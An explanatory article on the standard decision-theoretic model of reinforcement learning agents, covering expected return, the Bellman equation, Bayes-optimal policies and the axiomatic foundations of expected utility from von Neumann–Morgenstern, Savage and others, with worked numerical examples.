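# Expected utility and Bayes-optimal decision making as the standard model of reinforcement learning agents

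## What is the standard model of a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring reward. The usual model of an ideal agent comes from decision theory, where the agent acts to maximize its expected total reward. If the agent does not know how its environment works, it assigns a probability to each possibility, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the behaviour that earns the most reward when averaged over the possibilities according to their probabilities. Theorists call this behaviour Bayes-optimal, after Bayes' rule, which the agent uses to update the probabilities.

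Algorithm designers try to approximate this ideal agent. Other researchers use it to reason about machines that nobody has built. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent of this kind as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

### The interaction loop

The model divides the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. For example, a robot in a maze sees a corridor, turns left, sees a door and receives a reward of 0. The environment is everything outside the agent, including people. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot, whose environment includes the user's replies. The reward usually comes from a human designer, who chooses it to encourage some behaviour.

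The history is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far. For the robot it begins "corridor, left, door, 0". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. "Always turn left" is a policy that doesn't depend on the history, while "open any door not yet opened" does. In general the history matters because a single observation may not determine where the agent is. Murphy notes that the same picture of a door could fit many places in a maze. Each place might require a different action.

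Much of the theory removes this difficulty by assumption. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent sees the state of the environment, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The actions are steering, choosing a speed and braking. The state includes the track and may include the car's speed. The reward is 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else. The game is an MDP only if the state includes speed, because two cars at the same spot with different speeds will be in different places a moment later.

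With that reward a slow driver and a fast one both collect 1. What separates them is discounting. The return is the sum of the rewards along a history, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the faster driver does better. Discounting also keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded. One can read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, in which case an agent with γ = 0.95 expects to last about 20 steps. Some theorists prefer the average reward per step for tasks that never end, but the discounted sum is the common choice.

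### Expectation, value and the Bellman equation

The same policy can lead to different returns on different occasions, because the environment may involve chance. The model therefore ranks policies by their expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this kind of average with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much someone prefers it. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so carrying it is the better choice under the theory.

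The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onwards. A small corridor, adapted from an example of Murphy's, shows how value falls with distance from a goal. Three cells lie in a row between a dead end on the left and a goal on the right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and entering either end stops the episode. If γ is 0.9 and the agent follows the best policy, the cell next to the goal has a value of 1, because the agent collects the reward on its next step. The middle cell is one step further back and has a value of 0.9, and the cell beside the dead end has a value of 0.81.

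Each of these numbers follows from its neighbour's, and the Bellman equation states the pattern in general. For the best policy it reads

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the expected reward now, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the middle cell, stepping right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and stepping left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the best action is to step right. For a fixed policy the equation has the same form, with an average over that policy's actions in place of the maximum.

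So far, every move in the corridor has had a certain outcome. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery and each move has a one-in-five chance of failing, leaving the agent where it was. The value V of the cell next to the goal then satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.976. V is less than 1 because slipping can delay the reward, and V averages the discounted reward over the possible delays, weighted by their probabilities.

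The equation is useful because it replaces a sum over endless futures with a relation between one step and the next. It can also be solved by starting with a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. In the dry corridor, with a guess of 0 for every cell, the values go from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0.9, 1), then (0.81, 0.9, 1), where they stay. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, and γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Such an MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and does not randomise.

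The discount factor affects which actions are optimal. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both directions are equally good in the middle cell. They are also equally good there with γ = 1, because the agent can go left, turn round and still collect the full reward of 1.

### Bayes's rule

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are known. A learning agent usually lacks them. The Bayesian approach represents the gap in its knowledge by a prior, which is a set of probabilities over the environments it might be in, and turns the prior into a posterior as the history grows. Bayes's rule governs the change:

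P(environment | history) = P(history | environment) × P(environment) / P(history)

Take a slot machine that is either good, paying out on 3/4 of plays, or bad, paying out on 1/4. Before any play the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The first play pays out. A good machine would do that with probability 0.75 and a bad one with probability 0.25, so the probability that the machine is good becomes

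(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75.

A second payout raises it to 0.9, and a loss after that brings it back to 0.75. Only the machine's responses count as evidence. The agent's actions cancel out of the formula because, given the same history, its policy would have chosen them on either machine.

There can be more than two candidates. In Murphy's version, an agent faces two machines whose payout rates could each be anything from 0 to 1. Its prior is flat for the first machine and peaks around 1/2 for the second. Both priors have a mean of 1/2, but a more concentrated prior takes more evidence to shift, so a single payout raises the estimate to 2/3 for the first machine and only to 3/5 for the second.

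### The objective, written twice

In a known environment μ (mu), the agent's objective is to find the policy π (pi) with the highest expected return:

J(π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) G(h)

The sum runs over complete histories h. The probability of a history is the product, over all its steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the response.

If the agent does not know μ, the instruction to maximise this quantity is, as *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013) puts it, "ill-posed": different environments favour different policies, and nothing yet determines how to trade them off. A prior ξ (xi) over environments supplies the missing weights:

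J(π, ξ) = Σ ξ(μ) J(π, μ)

Here the sum is over environments, and the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes it. Suppose the agent has two plays, without discounting, and can choose between the new machine just described and an old machine that it knows pays 1 on half of all plays.

| Policy | Expected return if the new machine is good | Expected return if it is bad | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
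| Play the old machine twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Play the new machine twice | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Try the new one; stay if it pays, otherwise switch | 1.4375 | 0.6875 | 1.0625 |

The policy of trying and then deciding is Bayes-optimal because it has the highest average under the prior, although it is not the best policy in either environment. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) makes the general point that a Bayes-optimal policy need not be optimal for the true MDP. With a different prior, another policy could have the highest average. If the agent had begun 90 per cent sure that the machine was good, that policy would have been playing it twice, with an average of 1.4. The Bayes-optimal policy in the table also depends on the history, even though the machines never change state.

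These figures reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The expectation inside J(π, μ) covers chance in the world. An agent that knows the machine is good still loses one play in four, and further learning can't change that. The average over ξ covers the agent's ignorance of whether the machine is good or bad, which more plays would reduce. The objective multiplies both kinds of probability together without distinguishing them, but only ignorance gives the agent a reason to experiment. A later section explains how a Bayes-optimal agent plans its experiments.

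An agent told at the outset which machine it faced would have an expected return of 1.5 or 1, for an average of 1.25, while the best policy without that information has an expected return of 1.0625. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that the informed policy's expected return is always an upper bound on that of the Bayes-optimal policy, and that the two are equal if, for instance, the prior gives all its weight to the truth. The difference, here 0.1875, is the regret averaged over the prior. Since the 1.25 is the same whatever the agent does, the same policy minimises this average regret and maximises the Bayesian objective. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this equivalence for MDPs in general.

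### Where the model came from

The idea of averaging utilities dates back at least to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli held that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 for it and a pauper could not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. One should therefore average utility rather than money. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising an expected utility. They took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived those from a person's preferences too.

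Richard Bellman's work on multi-step decisions, called dynamic programming, dates from the early 1950s. Reinforcement learning had a separate origin in psychology, which *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) traces to Edward Thorndike's 1898 experiments on cats in puzzle boxes. Marvin Minsky built a trial-and-error learning machine for his 1954 doctoral thesis and suggested the link to dynamic programming in 1961. By 1992, when Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published their analysis of the Q-learning algorithm, the MDP and its expected return had become the setting for the modern field.

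Statisticians and reinforcement learning researchers still use different terms. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) matches a statistician's decision rule to a policy, utility to return, and the expected utility of acting optimally from now on to the optimal value. Matching utility to return assumes that the utility can be written as a sum of rewards, which is not obviously true of every utility.

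### A norm, a description or a mechanism

Someone who calls an agent an expected utility maximiser may be making any of three claims. The normative claim is that an ideal agent ought to choose this way, given its aims and probabilities. The behavioural claim is that the agent's choices match those of a maximiser, whatever produces them. The computational claim is that the agent internally represents probabilities and utilities and calculates with them.

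Evidence against one claim may not refute the others. People often choose differently from what expected utility theory predicts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not settle how they should choose. A claim about an agent's behaviour can also be true when a claim about its mechanism is false, and vice versa. A program for the corridor that consists only of the instruction "step right" behaves exactly as a return maximiser would, but it contains no probabilities, values or averaging. Another program might carefully calculate expected returns from a map that has left and right reversed, and walk into the dead end.

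Some practical reinforcement learning methods choose actions by comparing their estimated values, and others do not. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return, and the trained policy can choose actions without estimating their values. Maximising expected return is the goal of the training, but the trained system may not behave like a maximiser or compute like one.

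The word "preference" is similarly ambiguous. Under the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice, so a utility function only summarises behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, a utility function describes something about the chooser's mind.

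Writers on reinforcement learning sometimes conflate these claims. Yang and Wang justify reward maximisation with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and conclude that it is "safe to assume" that an intelligent entity will always take the action with the highest expected utility. They then grant that real decision-makers can violate the theorem's assumptions. This concession matters more than they allow, because the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms and gives no reason to think that every intelligent entity has such preferences.

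## Why maximise the expectation of a utility?

Averaging is only one way to judge an option whose outcome is uncertain. A cautious person might consider only the worst outcome, and someone in a hurry might consider only the most likely one. The classic argument for averaging is the theorem from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), introduced in the previous section. Its axioms concern how someone ranks lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Moscati recounts in *Retrospectives* (2016) that the economist Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility theory. The theory nevertheless dominated economists' work on risky choice from the early 1950s to the 1990s.

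A person's ranking of outcomes is not enough to predict their choices under risk. In an example of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. This ranking doesn't determine whether they would choose coffee over a coin toss between tea and milk. Choosing the coffee suggests that its advantage over milk is greater than tea's advantage over coffee. Adjusting the odds of the coin until the person is indifferent between the two options gives the ratio of these advantages. The theorem extends this measurement to any number of outcomes.

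### The four axioms

Suppose a dispatcher has to choose a route for a parcel. The parcel may arrive on time, arrive late, come back to the depot or go missing. Each route gives these four outcomes known probabilities, which makes it a lottery. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1.

Mixing two lotteries p and r gives a third, αp + (1 − α)r, which runs p with probability α and r otherwise. If p delivers on time with probability 0.7 and r with probability 0.3, an even mixture delivers on time with probability 0.5. The notation p ≿ q means that the dispatcher considers p at least as good as q, p ≻ q means that the dispatcher considers p strictly better, and p ~ q means that the dispatcher considers them equally good.

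The first axiom, completeness, requires that p ≿ q or q ≿ p for any lotteries p and q. The dispatcher can therefore compare any two options, though they may tie. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that real people can always do this. They noted that a theory without completeness is possible, but that utility then becomes a list of several numbers instead of one.

Transitivity requires that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. It rules out cycles, such as preferring the motorway to the coast road, the coast road to the mountain pass, and the pass to the motorway.

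Under continuity, if p ≿ q ≿ r, then there is some probability α for which αp + (1 − α)r ~ q. Suppose the dispatcher ranks punctual delivery above late delivery and late delivery above loss. Then some gamble between punctual delivery and loss is as good as certain lateness. Continuity therefore rules out treating any outcome as so terrible that no chance of it is small enough to accept. If the parcel contained a donor organ, a dispatcher who refused any added chance of losing it, however small, for the sake of punctuality would violate continuity.

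Independence requires that, for any lotteries p, q and r and any α above 0 and up to 1,

p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.

The same then holds for strict preference and for ties. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a strike, which would send the parcel back to the depot whichever route the dispatcher picks. Suppose also that the union has already decided whether to strike but has not announced its decision. If there is a strike, the choice of route makes no difference, and if there isn't, the dispatcher faces the original choice, so the possible strike gives no reason to switch routes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) motivate the axiom in the same way in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, using a coin toss whose result is still hidden.

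Judging options by their worst outcome violates the independence axiom. Suppose the worst outcome of taking the coast road is a return to the depot, while on the motorway the parcel may be lost. The coast road is then better under the worst-case rule. Now mix each route with certain loss, so that the parcel has a one-half chance of being sent by that route and is otherwise lost. Both mixtures have loss as their worst outcome, so they tie under the rule, but independence requires the mixture with the coast road to be better. A later section discusses experiments in which people also violate independence, and whether they are wrong to do so.

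Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original list of axioms does not include one called independence. Their axioms are about mixing utilities rather than lotteries, so two lotteries with the same utility are interchangeable in any mixture from the start. This interchangeability is much of what the independence axiom adds in the modern version.

### The proof

The proof for finitely many outcomes turns every lottery into a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and then compares the gambles.

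Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. For the dispatcher, these are punctual delivery and loss. If b and w tie, all lotteries tie and a constant utility represents the ranking; otherwise, b ≻ w.

The next step uses independence to show that a larger chance of b is always better. Mixing both b and w with w shows that any gamble between them with some chance of b is better than w for certain. Suppose one gamble gives an 80 per cent chance of b and another gives a 50 per cent chance, with w otherwise. The second is equivalent to running the first with probability 5/8 and taking w for certain with probability 3/8. Because the first gamble is better than w, independence implies that it is also better than this mixture. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

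Continuity then supplies the utilities. For each outcome x there is a probability u(x) such that

x ~ u(x) b + (1 − u(x)) w.

Only one such probability exists, because any larger chance of b would be better than x and any smaller one would be worse. This probability is the utility of x, which is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. Suppose the dispatcher considers late delivery exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of on-time delivery and a 20 per cent chance of loss, and a return to the depot exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of each. The utilities are then 1 for on time, 0.8 for late, 0.5 for returned and 0 for lost.

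It remains to evaluate lotteries with several possible outcomes. Independence allows the dispatcher to replace any outcome in a lottery with an equally good gamble, without making the lottery better or worse. Take a coast road that delivers on time with probability 0.3, late with probability 0.5, and sends the parcel back with probability 0.2. Replacing "late" with its 80–20 gamble moves 0.4 of probability to "on time" and 0.1 to "lost". Replacing "returned" with its even gamble moves 0.1 to each. Only the best and worst outcomes are left, and the chance of the best is

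0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

This sum is also the expected utility of the coast road. In general, replacing every outcome of a lottery p in this way gives a chance Σ p(x)u(x) of the best outcome. Since a larger chance of the best outcome is always better, the dispatcher must rank lotteries by their expected utility.

| | On time | Late | Returned | Lost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
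| Utility of the outcome | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Probability on the coast road | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Probability on the motorway | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.78 |

The dispatcher should take the coast road, although the motorway is more than twice as likely to deliver on time. The margin is narrow and depends on how much the dispatcher minds lateness. If late delivery had a utility of 0.7, the motorway would have the higher expected utility, 0.77 to 0.75, even though the order of the four outcomes would be the same. Two judgements, one about lateness and one about returns, are enough to rank every lottery over these outcomes.

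Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Independence holds because the expected utility of αp + (1 − α)r is α times that of p plus (1 − α) times that of r. The r term is the same in both mixtures, so it cancels when they are compared. Anyone who rejects expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities must therefore reject at least one of the axioms.

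### Rescaling the utilities

The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we multiply the dispatcher's utilities by 20 and subtract 5, the four outcomes have utilities of 15, 11, 5 and −5. The coast road then has an expected utility of 11 and the motorway 10.6, so the coast road is still the better choice. In general, if v(x) = a u(x) + c with a positive, then u and v rank all lotteries the same way, because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1 and the expected value of v is therefore a times the expected value of u, plus c.

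These are the only changes that are safe for every lottery. Suppose some other utility v represents the same preferences. Each outcome x is as good as a gamble that gives b with probability u(x) and w otherwise, so v must give x and this gamble the same value:

v(x) = u(x) v(b) + (1 − u(x)) v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)] u(x) + v(w).

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with temperature. When people could say only that one body was warmer than another, any numbers in the right order would have served as a temperature scale. Gas thermometers later fixed the scale up to a choice of zero and unit. Mixing lotteries does the same for utility. On every permitted scale, late delivery lies 80 per cent of the way from loss to punctual delivery. But it makes no sense to say that late delivery is 1.6 times as good as a return, since that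 ratio changes with the zero point.

Numbers that only put outcomes in the right order can therefore lead to wrong choices. If someone scored the dispatcher's outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0, the motorway would average 2.3 and the coast road 2.1, so maximising the average would select the route the dispatcher likes less. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh warn that the theorem justifies maximising an expectation only if the numbers are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Rewards that a designer picks by intuition are not guaranteed to be such utilities.

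Adding a constant also requires care in reinforcement learning, where the outcomes are whole histories. Adding the same constant once to the utility of each history is harmless, but adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours longer histories. For example, in the dry corridor from the previous section, with γ = 0.9 and an extra reward of 1 per step, an agent next to the goal gets a return of 2 by entering it, but 10 by wandering up and down for ever. A later section discusses when a utility over histories can be written as a sum of rewards.

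### The machine-checked proof

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Li proves that the utility function exists, by constructing it as described above, and that it is unique up to rescaling. Li also proves that two forms of independence are equivalent, one stated for ≿ and one that handles strict preference and ties separately. Li assumes a finite set of outcomes and leaves infinite sets to future work.

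A proof checker confirms that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but it doesn't check whether the axioms are the intended ones. Li's continuity axiom, as printed, is too strong. A variant of the standard axiom requires that, if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and another is strictly worse. Li's version requires the same whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r. When q is p itself, this means that some mixture of p and r must be better than p. For the dispatcher, some gamble between punctual delivery and loss would have to be better than guaranteed punctual delivery, which contradicts independence. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the printed axioms, so Li's theorem is correct but covers only that trivial case.

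The usual theorem doesn't have this problem, and it also has a machine-checked proof. In *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, to show that their axioms are necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function. Because the axioms are necessary, every expected utility maximiser satisfies them, including those with real preferences, so the axioms can't be too strong in the way that Li's are.

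Li also presents code for applications to AI, but much of it is placeholder. In the part on learning rewards from preference data, the function meant to construct a utility returns 0 for every outcome. The same part declares as an axiom that a reward model fitted to suitable data yields a complete and transitive ranking.

### What the theorem does not show

Utility need not be proportional to money. Bernoulli's ticket, described in the previous section, gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. His proposal amounts to using the logarithm of a person's total wealth as the utility. Someone who owns W ducats and buys the ticket for 9,000 ends up with either W + 11,000 or W − 9,000. The purchase raises expected utility only if (W + 11,000)(W − 9,000) is greater than W², which is true when W is above 49,500. A poorer person should refuse, even though the ticket brings an average profit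 of 1,000 ducats. This aversion to risk comes entirely from the shape of the logarithm, which rises more slowly as wealth grows. A utility that rose faster as wealth grew would make the same person seek risks.

An agent that satisfies the axioms cannot be averse to risk in utility itself. The dispatcher's return to the depot has a utility of 0.5 because it is as good as an even gamble between outcomes with utilities of 1 and 0. Anyone who accepts the axioms but still wants to be more cautious than they would be by maximising expected utility has measured the utilities wrongly.

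Utility need not measure pleasure. The numbers represent a ranking, whatever the reasons behind it, so a dispatcher who prefers to lose parcels could satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They wondered whether they had left out the thrill or dread of gambling, and concluded that their axioms allow no separate utility for it. Under the axioms, a two-stage gamble is the same lottery as a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities, even for someone who enjoys the suspense. They considered this assumption reasonable, at least until economists had a much more refined psychology to draw on.

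The theorem also gives no way to compare utilities between people. Multiplying one dispatcher's utilities by 1,000 changes none of that dispatcher's choices, but those utilities would then far outweigh a colleague's in any total. Adding utilities across people therefore requires a further assumption about how to match their scales.

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone calculates utilities. For a ranking that obeys the axioms, it establishes the behavioural claim from the previous section but not the computational one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that ordinary people don't measure their utilities exactly, but replied that people don't measure heat exactly in daily life either, though physicists had to do so to build a science. In *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Moscati (2023) reviews methodological questions, including whether utility functions correspond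 to real mental entities, and reports that many of them still have no agreed answer.

Finally, the dispatcher knew the probability of every outcome on every route. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted probabilities as long-run frequencies. A dispatcher might estimate these from thousands of earlier parcels, but a newcomer to an unfamiliar environment would lack them. In a footnote, they mentioned the alternative of deriving probabilities and utilities together from a single set of axioms, which Savage later did.

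## Where do the agent's probabilities come from?

A dispatcher new to a town has no records of how often its drivers strike, but must still choose routes. Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti proposed that a person's willingness to bet reveals their probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if there is a strike and nothing otherwise. If the dispatcher would buy it at any price below 0.25 and sell it at any price above 0.25, their probability of a strike is 0.25.

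A person can rule out a guaranteed loss only if the prices they would pay for bets obey the laws of probability. A dispatcher who would pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a strike, and 0.7 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is no strike, could end up paying 1.1 for a pair that always pays 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that the Dutch book argument assumes someone who is always ready to take one side or the other of any bet, and wonders whether any financier has ever felt bound to do so. The argument also treats money as if it were utility. Savage avoided this by deriving probabilities and utilities together.

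### Savage's postulates

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) describes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. In one example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten". The acts are to break the egg into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and wastes the other five eggs if it is rotten. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state, and the description does not use probabilities.

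A state in this sense fully describes whatever the person is uncertain about, unlike a state of an MDP, which changes from step to step. For a reinforcement learning agent, the state would specify how the environment responds to every possible sequence of actions, and a policy would be an act. Savage likewise treats a whole plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", as a single act.

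Savage's postulate P1 requires preferences between acts to be complete and transitive. P2 formalizes the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts does not depend on the states in which they have the same consequence. The table shows a dispatcher's choice of road before and after the firm books a train to carry parcels during a strike.

| Act | No strike, coast road dry | No strike, coast road flooded | Strike |
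|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | on time | returned | returned |
| Motorway | late | late | returned |
| Coast road, with the train booked | on time | returned | late |
| Motorway, with the train booked | late | late | late |

The train changes the outcome only in a strike, and it does so in the same way for both roads. Under P2, a dispatcher who preferred the coast road before must therefore still prefer it, even though the motorway now guarantees the same result in every state.

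Savage motivates the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would win. He should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. This reasoning is sound only if the act doesn't influence the event. A driver might prefer not to brake if a crash is coming anyway, and also prefer not to brake if no crash is coming, but it would be wrong to conclude that he shouldn't brake, since braking might prevent the crash. The states therefore have to specify what would happen under each act, such as "braking would prevent a crash".

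P3 requires a person to rank consequences the same way in every event, where an event is a set of states. If the dispatcher prefers late delivery to loss, then replacing loss with late delivery in some event improves an act, unless the dispatcher treats that event as impossible. P4 requires that the person's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. P5 requires the person to prefer at least one consequence to another.

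P6 is a continuity condition. If a person strictly prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse the preference. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It requires that an act at least as good as every consequence of another act be at least as good as that act itself, both overall and given any event.

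### From preferences to probabilities

Savage's derivation starts with bets. He imagines someone who has a brown egg and a white egg and will win a dollar if the one they name turns out to be good. Both eggs will be replaced with good ones afterwards, so only the dollar is at stake. If the person names the brown egg, they consider it more likely to be good than the white one. P4 ensures that a different prize would give the same ranking of events.

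P2 makes this ranking additive. Suppose that at most one of a strike, a flood and a snowstorm can happen, and that the dispatcher considers a strike more likely than a flood. The dispatcher must then also consider "strike or snowstorm" more likely than "flood or snowstorm", because adding a prize for a snowstorm changes both bets in the same way.

An additive ranking is still not enough to determine probabilities. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, cite an example with five states in which no assignment of probabilities reproduces the ranking. When some assignment does and the set of states is finite, many others usually do too.

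P6 solves both problems by making the set of events very fine. Suppose the dispatcher firmly believes a coin is fair, so that all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses seem equally likely. If they would rather bet on a strike than on 307 of these sequences, but would rather bet on 308 sequences than on a strike, their probability of a strike is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. Longer sequences narrow the range until only one number fits. Savage assumed P6 rather than such a coin because P6 seemed to him easier to accept, though it is logically stronger. He proved that it allows divisions as fine as the coin's.

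Next, to find the utility of late delivery, the dispatcher looks for an event such that "on time if the event happens, lost otherwise" is exactly as good as late delivery for certain. If the event has a probability of 0.8, late delivery has a utility of 0.8. The rest of the proof resembles the one in the previous section, with events in place of known probabilities. Savage converted acts into lotteries and applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) shows that the conversion is unnecessary, because the sure-thing principle allows the dispatcher to replace each consequence of an act with an equally good bet.

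The result is that the person ranks acts by

Σ P(Eᵢ) u(xᵢ)

where the act has consequence xᵢ in event Eᵢ. As *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states the full theorem, preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if they have this form, with a unique probability measure that can be divided as finely as one likes and a utility that is bounded. Only some of the postulates are needed for consistency, however. P6 also demands a rich supply of events, so a person with only a few states in mind could maximise expected utility and still violate it.

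### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler derivation by again assuming that some probabilities are known. They distinguished roulette lotteries, whose probabilities are known, from horse lotteries, whose probabilities are not. In the modern version of their theory, an act assigns a roulette lottery to each state. For example, the dispatcher might consider an act that delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.5 if there is a strike and 0.8 if there isn't, and otherwise loses it.

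Acts of this kind can be mixed state by state, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to them directly. Two further axioms require that the person prefers some act to another, and that an act is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state. The dispatcher finds the probability of a strike by comparing "on time if there is a strike, lost otherwise" with a roulette lottery between on-time delivery and loss. If the two are equally good when the roulette lottery gives a 0.25 probability of on-time delivery, the dispatcher's probability of a strike is 0.25. Independence implies that the same weights apply to every act, so the act above has an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.725.

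The derivation works with as few as two states and needs no counterpart of P6, but it assumes that the agent takes some probabilities as given. In the reading notes *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, JonahS finds their paper vague about what makes those probabilities "physical".

### Deriving probabilities from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the rewards are usually given but the probabilities are not. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) starts from this setting. One of m possible events will happen, and the agent can accept or reject a contract x = (x₁, …, xₘ). If it accepts, it receives the reward xᵢ when event i happens. For example, if the two events are a strike and no strike, an agent that accepts the contract (3, −1) gains 3 if there is a strike and loses 1 otherwise.

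Sunehag and Hutter call an agent rational if it meets four conditions:

1. Every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract x is acceptable if and only if −x is rejectable.
3. If x and y are acceptable, so is λx + γy for any λ and γ that are not negative.
4. A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and one that loses in every event is not.

Suppose the agent is indifferent about (3, −1), so that both it and its reverse, (−3, 1), are acceptable. The conditions then require the agent to reject (2, −1). If (2, −1) were acceptable too, the agent would have to accept five copies of it together with four copies of (−3, 1). The total is (10 − 12, −5 + 4) = (−2, −1), a loss in either event, which condition 4 forbids.

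Probabilities of 1/4 for a strike and 3/4 for no strike reproduce both judgements. They give (3, −1) an expected reward of 0 and (2, −1) an expected reward of −0.25. They also determine the agent's response to every other contract. For example, the agent must accept (−1, 1), which has an expected reward of 0.5.

The general theorem is that for any rational agent there are unique probabilities pᵢ such that the agent accepts x if Σ pᵢxᵢ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. In the proof, each contract is a point in m-dimensional space. By condition 3, the acceptable points form a convex cone, which contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The rejectable points form its mirror image, and the two cones together fill the space.

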